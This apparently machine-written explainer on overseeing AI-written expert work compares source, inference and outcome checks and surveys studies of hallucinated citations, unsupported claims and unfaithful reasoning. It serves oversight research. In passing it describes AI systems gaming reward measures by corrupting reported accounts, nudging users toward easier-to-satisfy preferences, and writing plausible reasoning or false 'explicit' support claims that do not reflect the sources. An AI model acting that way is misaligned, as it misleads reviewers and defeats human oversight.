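# Checking an AI's sources and checking its reasoning: how to oversee expert work

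## What a reviewer can check in an AI's expert work

AI models now write legal memos, medical summaries, scientific reports and other documents that people used to commission from trained professionals. Most of these documents cite sources, which makes them look verifiable. A reviewer (a person or a second AI model) still has to check each document and decide whether to rely on it before a court, hospital or company acts on it.

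AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The term covers two difficulties that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. An AI may work faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

### Less time, and sometimes less skill

In *GDPval* (2025), a set of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled to test AI models, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and took 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert. The speedup fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the researchers counted the expert's time reviewing the work and redoing it when it fell short. A better model's work would need less redoing but would still need review. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone limits GPT-5's speedup to about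 3.6 times, however good its drafts are.

A reviewer can always save that time by skipping the review. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but that analyst's brief goes out with the two wrong figures. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

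In software projects, the volume of work may already be straining reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and write nothing. Still, the figures fit the paper's broader argument that volume may overwhelm reviewers long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect anomalies in them, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve, whatever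 the volume.

Reviewers may also lack the skill to check an AI's work. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, and the rules barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted. Even so, a generalist who reviews the system's diagnoses of hard cases may well be worse at diagnosing them than the system is. But checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and how much easier depends on what the reviewer checks.

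### Four checks

The *existence check* takes the least effort. The reviewer confirms that a cited source is real and that the citation identifies it correctly, using a register such as a library catalogue, a court database or a registry of clinical trials. Software can do most of this. The check catches the invented cases that lawyers have submitted in court filings.

A *support check* confirms that the source says what the AI cites it for. The reviewer needs the text of the source and has to find the relevant passage. A *source check* is an existence check, a support check, or both.

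*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 AI models. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links opened and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Opening a link is also a weaker test than checking that the cited work exists, because the link can lead to the wrong work. A reader who clicks a few links and finds real, relevant pages has therefore learned rather little about whether the claims are accurate.

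An *inference check* tests whether a conclusion follows from the facts and premises given for it. The reviewer can't look up the answer in a register or in the source, so they need subject knowledge. The barristers' chambers No5 says that a fake citation is easy to spot because it doesn't match an external register, whereas an answer that cites only genuine authorities may still misread the cases, miss the distinction that controls them or draw a conclusion they don't support.

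An *outcome check* tests whether the final answer is right, regardless of how the AI reached it. It needs a known answer, such as an exam key, a set of software tests or a later measurement. The check can then be quick and may require almost no expertise. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can mark a chemistry exam from the key.

### An invented example: the hospital memo

Suppose a hospital asks an AI model whether to adopt a drug. The hospital, the drug and the figures are all invented, but within the example the trial is real. In that trial the drug cut hospital admissions over a year, among patients over 65, from 10% to 6%. The model's memo cites the trial, reports those figures correctly, and notes that the hospital has 2,000 patients with the condition, of all ages. It then multiplies:

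2,000 × (10% − 6%) = 80

The memo concludes that the hospital will avoid 80 admissions a year. Only 500 of the 2,000 patients are over 65, however, and the trial established the effect only for patients of that age. The figure that the evidence supports is

500 × (10% − 6%) = 20

The other 60 admissions depend on the assumption, stated nowhere in the memo, that the drug would prevent as many admissions per head in younger patients as it did in older ones.

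| Check | Question | What the reviewer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is the trial real and correctly identified? | A register of trials or publications | Pass |
| Support | Did admissions among over-65s fall from 10% to 6%? | The trial report | Pass |
| Inference | Do 80 avoided admissions follow for these 2,000 patients? | Knowledge of medicine and of the hospital's patients | Fail: the evidence supports 20 |
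| Outcome | Did the hospital avoid 80 admissions? | A year of results and a fair comparison | Unavailable when the hospital must decide |

The memo passes the support check because it cites the trial for the trial's own result. If the model had attached the same citation to the sentence about 80 avoided admissions, a strict reviewer would have failed it, because that number isn't in the trial report. So where a writer puts a citation partly determines what counts as support and what counts as inference, and a writer who cites carefully can leave the weakest step in a document with no citation to check.

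A careful reader can spot the mismatch in age without medical training, but judging how much it matters requires medical knowledge. GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, calls this problem *indirectness*. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) define it as a mismatch between the clinical question and the best available evidence, and they list differences in age as a common case. They also warn against marking evidence down automatically, because the relative effect of a treatment is often similar across groups of patients, even when their initial risks differ.

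A fall from 10% to 6% is a relative reduction of 40%. Suppose a physician has good grounds to think the 40% holds for younger patients too, and that only 2% of them would enter hospital in a year without the drug. The drug would then prevent 12 admissions among the 1,500 younger patients (1,500 × 2% × 40%), for a total of 32. To reach 80 on this reasoning, younger patients would have to enter hospital as often as the over-65s do, which is unlikely for most conditions. The trial alone supports a figure of 20, but this doesn't mean that younger patients wouldn't benefit. A reviewer without the medical knowledge probably couldn't say whether to replace the 80 with 20, with 32, or with a request for more evidence.

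Checking the outcome would settle the matter, but the hospital could do this only after adopting the drug and waiting a year. Even then, it couldn't count avoided admissions directly. It would have to compare its patients with similar patients who did not take the drug, because admissions can rise or fall for other reasons.

Real reports contain similar errors. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from AI-written research reports. One AI agent searched each report's own sources for supporting evidence, while another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 by how far it went beyond the evidence. For all seven systems, on all four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers treat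 as materially misleading. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the share was at least 85%. The exact shares depend on the judge, but the systems differ widely. An earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models tested, all old by now, overgeneralized the findings in 26% to 73% of cases.

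### Judging the process or the outcome

*Process-based* oversight judges or rewards an AI by the steps it takes, while *outcome-based* oversight judges or rewards it by its final result alone. The terms come from AI training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school mathematics, with feedback on the steps in some cases and only on the final number in others. The difference matters because a model can reach the right number through wrong steps. In the best earlier result they cite, 14% of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one mistake in the working.

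*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to expert writing. Four AI searches all end in the correct answer, 1945. One answer rests on two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all derive from a single source. In the other two searches, the AI found conflicting evidence and either ignored it or cited it as support. All four get full marks on an outcome check. The problem in the second is also hard to catch by checking sources, because each of the three citations is real and supports the claim. The researchers also examined 256 answers from a commercial search assistant that had all passed an outcome check, and found that a third of them cited several pages that traced back to one source.

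For much expert work, a reviewer can't check the outcome. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, notes that outcome data for long-range forecasts, policy and planning are expensive or impossible to gather. When people trust such work, it is because they understand how it was done. Before the James Webb Space Telescope deployed, for example, engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the deployment plan.

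A reviewer who checks sources oversees only part of the process, since finding and reporting evidence are just some of the steps in the work. Ought sketches a procedure for reviewing medical literature that starts by clarifying the question and searching for candidate papers. The reader then asks of each study whether it is a randomised trial, whether its risk of bias is acceptable, and "Was the population studied similar to me?" A source check answers none of these questions. It confirms that the memo reports the trial accurately, but it doesn't show whether the model overlooked a contrary trial or applied this one to the wrong patients. In the hospital memo, the model skipped the question about the population.

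### A valid argument and a faithful one

A reviewer who checks an AI's reasoning may be asking whether the written argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, or whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The inference check covers only validity.

The hospital memo can illustrate both. Suppose the model really did get 80 by multiplying four percentage points by 2,000. Its account is then faithful, but the argument is still bad. Now suppose a different memo counts only the 500 older patients and arrives at 20. The argument is valid, but it played no part in producing the answer. The hospital's request had mentioned that a consultant expected about 20 avoided admissions, and the model took the number from there and wrote the calculation afterwards to fit.

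Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out the conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. The steps must affect the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some unstated factor, and the account must include every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but they accept that a faithful account can describe mistaken reasoning, because models sometimes reason badly.

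Neither property is the same as being convincing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with formalising the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one, which satisfies a human reader.

Validity in expert work is also looser than validity in logic. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) ask raters to judge whether each step is clinically defensible on the available evidence, without requiring strict proof. They score this separately from factual accuracy, and they caution that neither score is evidence of the model's internal process. A test of strict logic would be too easy to pass. If the sentence "the drug prevents as many admissions per head at every age" were added to the hospital memo, the figure of 80 would follow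 logically, and the reviewer would have to notice that nothing supports the new sentence.

A knowledgeable reader can test validity from the document and its sources. Testing faithfulness generally requires experiments on the model, such as removing the consultant's estimate from the request and seeing whether the answer changes. Validity matters more for a single decision, because a hospital with a sound argument for 20 can act on it wherever the model got the number. Faithfulness becomes more important when the hospital wants to know how the model will behave on the next memo, or whether something the model never mentioned is influencing its advice.

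### Where to put the scrutiny

A reviewer with limited time and uneven expertise cannot run every check on every claim, and people disagree about which checks to favour. Some would check sources first, because those checks take little effort and their results are hard to dispute. Others would have the reviewer judge each step of the reasoning. Some would judge an AI mainly by its results. Still others would match the depth of scrutiny to the type of question, as appellate courts do when they decide some questions afresh and defer to the lower court on others.

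A reviewer who checks the hospital memo's sources will find nothing wrong. One who reviews its reasoning step by step will find the error if they know enough medicine, and judging the memo by its results means waiting a year. A reviewer who followed the courts' approach might check the trial's figures lightly and spend the time saved on the memo's inference from patients over 65 to patients of every age.

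## The case for checking sources first, and what source checks miss

The hospital memo passes both source checks but still overstates the benefit by 60 admissions. People who favor checking sources first can accept this, because their claim is mainly about the order of checks. They think a reviewer should start by comparing a document with its sources, because no other check finds so many serious errors for so little effort.

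### A comparison with something outside the AI

A reviewer who judges an AI's reasoning can rely only on the AI's text and their own knowledge. When they don't know enough to judge, they may go by how convincing the text sounds, which is a poor guide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 questions that required written answers. AI judges scored each answer for how directly it addressed the question and, separately, for how closely it agreed with an expert's answer. Across the 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.08, so an answer that sounded on point was hardly more likely to be right.

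Sources exist independently of the AI. A reviewer can open the trial report and look for the figures 10% and 6%, and what they find doesn't depend on how well the memo is written. They need to understand the report, but not how to treat the condition. If two reviewers disagree, they can look at the same page together. A judge can also penalise a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case without first deciding who has the better argument. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of the motion.

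Checking the sources first can also save work. A conclusion that rests on an invented case needs new support even if the reasoning is sound. A reviewer who starts with the reasoning may spend an hour on one step before discovering that its premise was false.

Source checks also target a task that language models do badly, which is recalling sources from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal disputes to 21 models that had no search tools, and asked which precedents the court had relied on. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on tasks of this kind named a specific case or citation instead of declining to answer. The same models scored between about 40 and 96 when they only had to check a citation or case that the researchers supplied. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since naming several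 precedents exactly is much harder than judging one. A model with a search tool would also do better, but it would be consulting sources.

Manrique and colleagues found a similar weakness. Seven of their ten hardest written questions asked only for an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a statute applies. A clerk with access to the ruling or the statute could answer most of these in a few minutes.

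All of this assumes that reviewers open the sources. Court cases give some idea of what gets through when they don't.

### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of court cases involving such mistakes in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

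In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had also cited a non-existent case, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Courts have responded with rules as well as fines. One US state now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That wording clearly requires filers to check that each source exists, and arguably that it supports the claim it is cited for.

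The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline. The trend had looked worse a year earlier. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share that were invented or paired a real reference with the wrong case name fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They concluded that the problem would not correct itself, but the newer figures suggest that it may be starting to, at least for the fakes that judges notice.

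Nobody knows how many fake citations judges miss. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody spotted. It is also a poor guide to how common fake citations are compared with other errors, because a judge who can't find a cited case knows at once that something is wrong, but may take a misreading of a real case for ordinary advocacy. The database therefore shows that lawyers and litigants skip a quick check that would have caught a serious error, but not that fake citations are the most important error to catch.

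A fake citation shows that nobody checked it, which is a good reason for a reviewer to distrust the other citations. But it doesn't prove that the argument is bad. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win after citing fakes, "because they were right on the merits".

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journal checks caught only a fraction.

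### Programs that look up references

A simple program can run an existence check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering research questions, and tried to open each one. If a page didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed but had since gone offline. If there was no copy, they counted the address as fabricated. By this measure, the systems fabricated 3% to 13% of their addresses, though some of those pages may have existed because the archive is incomplete.

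Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and then writes a long report, had the highest. The other eight systems were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash with ordinary search, OpenAI's deep research agent, and two versions each of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All ten date from 2024 or 2025, so newer systems may well do better.

The remedy will probably remain useful after the measured rates are out of date. Rao and colleagues built their test into an 83-line tool and let three models from 2025 use it to correct their own citations. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool couldn't classify 10%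 to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits or sat behind a paywall. When the researchers tried 600 of these in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

A model can pass this tool's check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, nearly all of the leading models' links worked, so the tool would have flagged few problems.

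How easily someone can check that a court case exists depends on whether they can search a complete database. In the United States, court cases are harder to look up than web pages. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers a free program that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database, CourtListener, and flags any that it can't find. But the database is incomplete, and the test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that it didn't recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as fake, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the rest through other searches. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, and a tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

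### When the source is real but doesn't support the claim

Checking only that each cited authority exists would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations in the Colombian study. Manrique and colleagues took 5,140 citations to statutes, rulings and other legal authorities from the 15 models' answers to 350 of the questions, and had an AI judge classify each one. The judge classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real authority that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as pointing to one that didn't exist.

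Individual models varied widely around the average, from GPT-5.4, which got 90% of its citations right, to Nvidia's Nemotron 49B, which got 23%. None of the models could search the web, so the figures reflect what models remember, not what a legal research tool would produce. Legislation may also be an extreme case. Statutes and their articles have short numbers, so a wrong number will often match some real provision, whereas an invented case name usually matches nothing.

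In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and points of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that searches for quoted words would have found less to flag in the new brief, although the brief's account of the law was no better.

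*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether AI models can do the support check. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and planted errors at three levels of difficulty. The easy errors replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case. The medium errors used a different case that the same document had cited nearby, so the topic was usually similar. The hard errors kept the right case and changed only the page number. Each model saw the passage and the cited page, or the text of the case if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the source supported the claim.

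The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. On court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the nearby cases but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. They caught more of the wrong pages in briefs, 52% to 83%, perhaps because briefs make narrower claims. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

In one error that GPT-5 missed, a passage quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371. Page 371 discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, cited a sentence about context that isn't on the page. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrongly claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained the point. A reviewer who reads such an explanation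 without opening the page would probably believe it.

Some of these misses may not be real errors. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the altered page numbers may point to pages that do support the claim. Such labelling errors can't explain most of the gap between the easy and hard versions.

Models that caught more wrong pages tended to raise more false alarms. GPT-4o had the highest catch rate on court opinions, 61%, but it also rejected 35% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the sound citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages. Verma then told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. With these stricter instructions, catch rates on court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, and false alarms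 by 1 to 25 points.

These rates matter a great deal when most citations are sound. Suppose a document contains 50 citations, of which two point to the wrong page. Applying Verma's rates for court opinions gives the following averages:

| AI checker | Wrong pages caught, out of 2 | Sound citations flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| The same, with stricter instructions | 1.5 | 9.4 |
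| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| The same, with stricter instructions | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Someone using GPT-5.4 with the stricter instructions would look up about eleven citations to find one or two errors. That is less work than looking up all 50, but it misses a quarter of the errors. Verma concludes that stricter instructions make models flag more citations, right or wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. This seems too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, since the stricter instructions raised the share of wrong pages it caught by 15 points and its false alarm rate by one point.

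Liu and colleagues let the AI checker search for the cases itself. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from appeal briefs: non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong pages, altered quotations and false descriptions of what a court held. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors overall and 83% of the false descriptions, but only 53% of the wrong pages, partly because the free databases often lack page numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Verma's models were given the text of the page and still missed many of the errors.

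GPT-5 also needed about 15 steps of searching and reading per excerpt, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. Most of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, was more selective. About three-quarters of its flags were right, but it caught only 63% of the errors. For now, an AI model can narrow down which citations need checking, but a person still has to read them.

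### One document or several

Researchers commonly score a report's citations with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the sentence they accompany. If a report makes ten claims that need a citation and the cited sources support six of them, its citation recall is 60%. If nine of its twelve citations help support their sentences, its citation precision is 75%.

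A low score doesn't explain how the errors got in. Many research systems divide the work among several AI agents. Typically a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, devised a way to trace an unsupported sentence back to the agent that introduced the error. It begins with the agent that wrote the sentence and compares the sentence only with the material that this agent received:

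1. An AI judge collects every passage in that material that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't support it, the agent has made something up, and the trace stops there.
2. If they do, the judge sets aside any passage that came without a citation. If the rest no longer supports the sentence, the agent's error was to rely on uncited material.
3. The judge then compares the sentence's own citations with those of the passages behind it. The agent is at fault if it gave no citation or left out one that the sentence needs.
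4. If the agent passes all these tests, the judge moves to whichever agent wrote the supporting passage and starts again. The trace ends when the judge finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Suppose a report states that the hospital's drug cut admissions "in patients of all ages" and cites a trial that doesn't support this. The orchestrator copied the sentence and its citation accurately from the researcher's notes, so it didn't introduce the error. The researcher did, because the searcher's summary it worked from mentions only patients over 65.

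Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three leading open-source systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. The rate was 47% to 71% for agents that combined several documents into summaries, notes or chapters, and 17% to 93% for the orchestrators. Some of these mistakes were only missing citations, but at the researcher stage of the two stronger systems, most were claims that the agent's material didn't support.

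The systems used different models for different jobs, so the comparison isn't controlled, and Hirsch and colleagues attribute much of the variation to model strength. Results from one system, MS-Agent, suggest that the task matters too. Its searcher ran on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, and made mistakes in 0.9% of its single-document summaries. The agent that wrote the chapters ran on the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The AI judge also makes errors. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences, so small differences between agents mean little.

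A reviewer who can't check every citation might therefore start with sentences that draw on several sources. These sentences also take the longest to check for support, because the reviewer has to read all the sources and work out what they show together.

### What a flawless source check leaves out

A document may mislead readers by leaving something out, even if a reviewer confirms that every source exists and supports every sentence that cites it. A memo that cites one favourable trial and ignores two unfavourable ones can score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision, because both measures cover only what the memo contains.

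Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured how much AI systems leave out. They took questions from Cochrane reviews, which collect and weigh the studies on a medical question, and asked AI systems to answer them from the open web with the reviews themselves filtered out. They then split each review's published conclusion into single facts and checked the AI's answer for each one. Across the systems and settings they tested, the answers lacked between 55% and 85% of the facts. Not every missing fact is contrary evidence, and a short answer can reasonably omit some detail. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, compared with 0.34 for the best of the earlier systems. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95.

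More searching might not have helped much. Jung and colleagues closely read 20 logs of the systems' work. In 18, they found failures of synthesis, such as overstating how certain the evidence was, but only six had problems with finding or choosing sources. A support check could catch some of the synthesis failures, including invented effect sizes.

Legal databases make one kind of omission easy to detect. A brief may describe a real case accurately but not mention that a higher court later overturned it. Lawyers look for this with a *citator*, an index of how later decisions have treated a case. No such index exists for other omissions. Hicks reports that when the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Hicks's guide to which check catches which mistake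 lists only one remedy for these mistakes, a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Source checks can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three analyse the same patients and any error comes from that shared data, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. A reviewer who checks the citations one at a time will approve all three in either case, and would also have approved the single-source answers that Zhao and colleagues found.

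Using several AI models as reviewers has the same problem. In Manrique and colleagues' test, when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. Some of that shortfall comes from the weaker models having a vote, but the shared errors make agreement among models weaker evidence than it seems.

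A source check also can't verify a conclusion that appears in no source. The figure of 80 avoided admissions is in neither the trial report nor the hospital's records, because the model produced it by combining the two. Much of the value of expert work lies in such conclusions, since a client who wanted only what is in the sources could read them. When an expert's data don't support a conclusion, US courts call the distance between the two an "analytical gap". A source check can't establish whether the model drew its answer from the source or added the citation afterwards.

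### How far a strict support check can go

Some of these limits depend on how strictly the reviewer reads. Suppose a summary states that the drug "reduces hospital admissions" and cites the trial. A lenient reviewer would accept this because the trial did find a reduction, but a strict one would object that the trial covered only patients over 65 and the summary applies the result to everyone. The strict reviewer has checked a small inference without needing much medical knowledge.

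This kind of error is common enough to justify strict checking. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* found that some of the older models it tested frequently overgeneralised findings, and Jung and colleagues list overly broad conclusions among the usual faults of more recent systems. In law, too, checking whether a source supports a claim involves more than matching words. Verma points out that whether a case supports a claim may depend on an analogy between two disputes or on how widely the court meant its ruling to apply.

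A reviewer could go further and demand a citation for every factual sentence, which would expose the memo's figure of 80. Similarly, the tracing method of Hirsch and colleagues flags sentences that lack a needed citation. It also has a judge check whether passages from several documents, read together, support a sentence. On this view, an inference check is just a support check on a sentence that is harder to support.

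A support check becomes slower and easier to dispute as it becomes stricter. Jung and colleagues asked two doctors to judge whether a Cochrane review supported individual facts in AI-written conclusions, contradicted them, or did neither. The doctors agreed on only 69% of the facts. Across this task and a related one, they took an average of six minutes per fact. At that rate, a doctor would need four hours to check a memo with 40 such claims. A check this strict loses much of its appeal because it needs an expert, and two experts may disagree about the result.

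Strict source checks also produce false alarms. If the memo had given the correct figure of 20, a reviewer who insisted on finding every number in a source would have rejected that too, because neither the trial report nor the hospital's records contain it. To accept 20 and reject 80, the reviewer needs medical knowledge that a simple source check doesn't require.

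## The case for judging each step and the case for judging the result

A reviewer who wants to know whether 80 or 20 is the better figure for the hospital can examine the step that produced the number, or wait a year and see what happens. AI researchers disagree about which kind of check to rely on. Most of them are thinking about training, where a developer decides what to reward, but a reviewer with one afternoon to check a memo faces much the same choice.

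### The argument for steps

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes. They want AI systems to split a long task into short ones that people can understand and judge directly. This suits work whose outcome nobody will ever see. For example, archaeologists can't observe when someone made the first stone tools, so any trust they have in a date comes from trusting each step behind it.

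Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that AI systems will learn to game whatever measure of success people give them. Suppose a company trains an AI adviser on its business returns. The adviser learns to do whatever raises the reported returns, which usually means making good decisions but could also mean corrupting the accounts. A more capable adviser can find more of these shortcuts, and Stuhlmüller and Byun think the problem could eventually lead to catastrophe. They propose training the adviser to take actions that a human supervisor approves of in advance, and giving the supervisor AI tools for evaluating those actions.

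Uesato and colleagues make a narrower version of this argument. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still influence them, but it gets no extra reward for nudges that make them easier to satisfy later. This works only if people judge single actions well. If a supervisor approves whatever looks sensible, the model may learn to write reasoning that pleases its readers without describing how it reached the answer.

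Judging the steps has a more practical advantage for a reviewer because it shows where the mistake is. If the hospital learns only that the figure of 80 is wrong, it has to redo the memo, but if it learns that the memo applied a result for over-65s to everyone, it can correct one line.

### The argument for results

A sound method is of little use if the answer is wrong. An engineer who chooses the right equations but gets the last multiplication wrong has still specified the wrong beam, and the correct earlier steps don't make the building any safer.

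Judging steps also takes more work. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the label for a final answer took one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while a worked solution took hundreds. In mathematics and software, a program can often check the answer, but checking the steps has usually meant paying people to read them, which *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls expensive and hard to scale.

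The reviewer may also fail to recognise a good method. A developer can score the layout of a computer chip by its area and power consumption without knowing how to design one. Uesato and colleagues point out that the developer would need detailed expert knowledge to score each design decision. Even an expert might reject a good decision because no human designer would have made it. Stuhlmüller and Byun discuss MuZero, a program that reached expert level at go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. If people had rewarded only the moves they understood, it might not have reached that level.

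Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that judging the result has tended to work better in the past. Systems for vision and language began as sets of separate, understandable parts, and developers replaced them with networks trained as a whole, which did much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that advanced process-based systems could resist this pressure by rejecting any change that blurred the role of one of their parts. A reader of their post asked why the people running such a system would build in that rule when they could get better results without it. Another reply was that training on outcomes alone is also risky, because the system may behave badly in situations that the training didn't cover. A commenter on Ought's post on the forum LessWrong suggested using the limited supply of human supervision to specify the desired outcome better.

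As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues propose judging the outcome when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging the process otherwise. By this rule, the hospital should have someone review the memo's steps, since it has no measure of success it can use before it decides.

### How training scores an answer or a step

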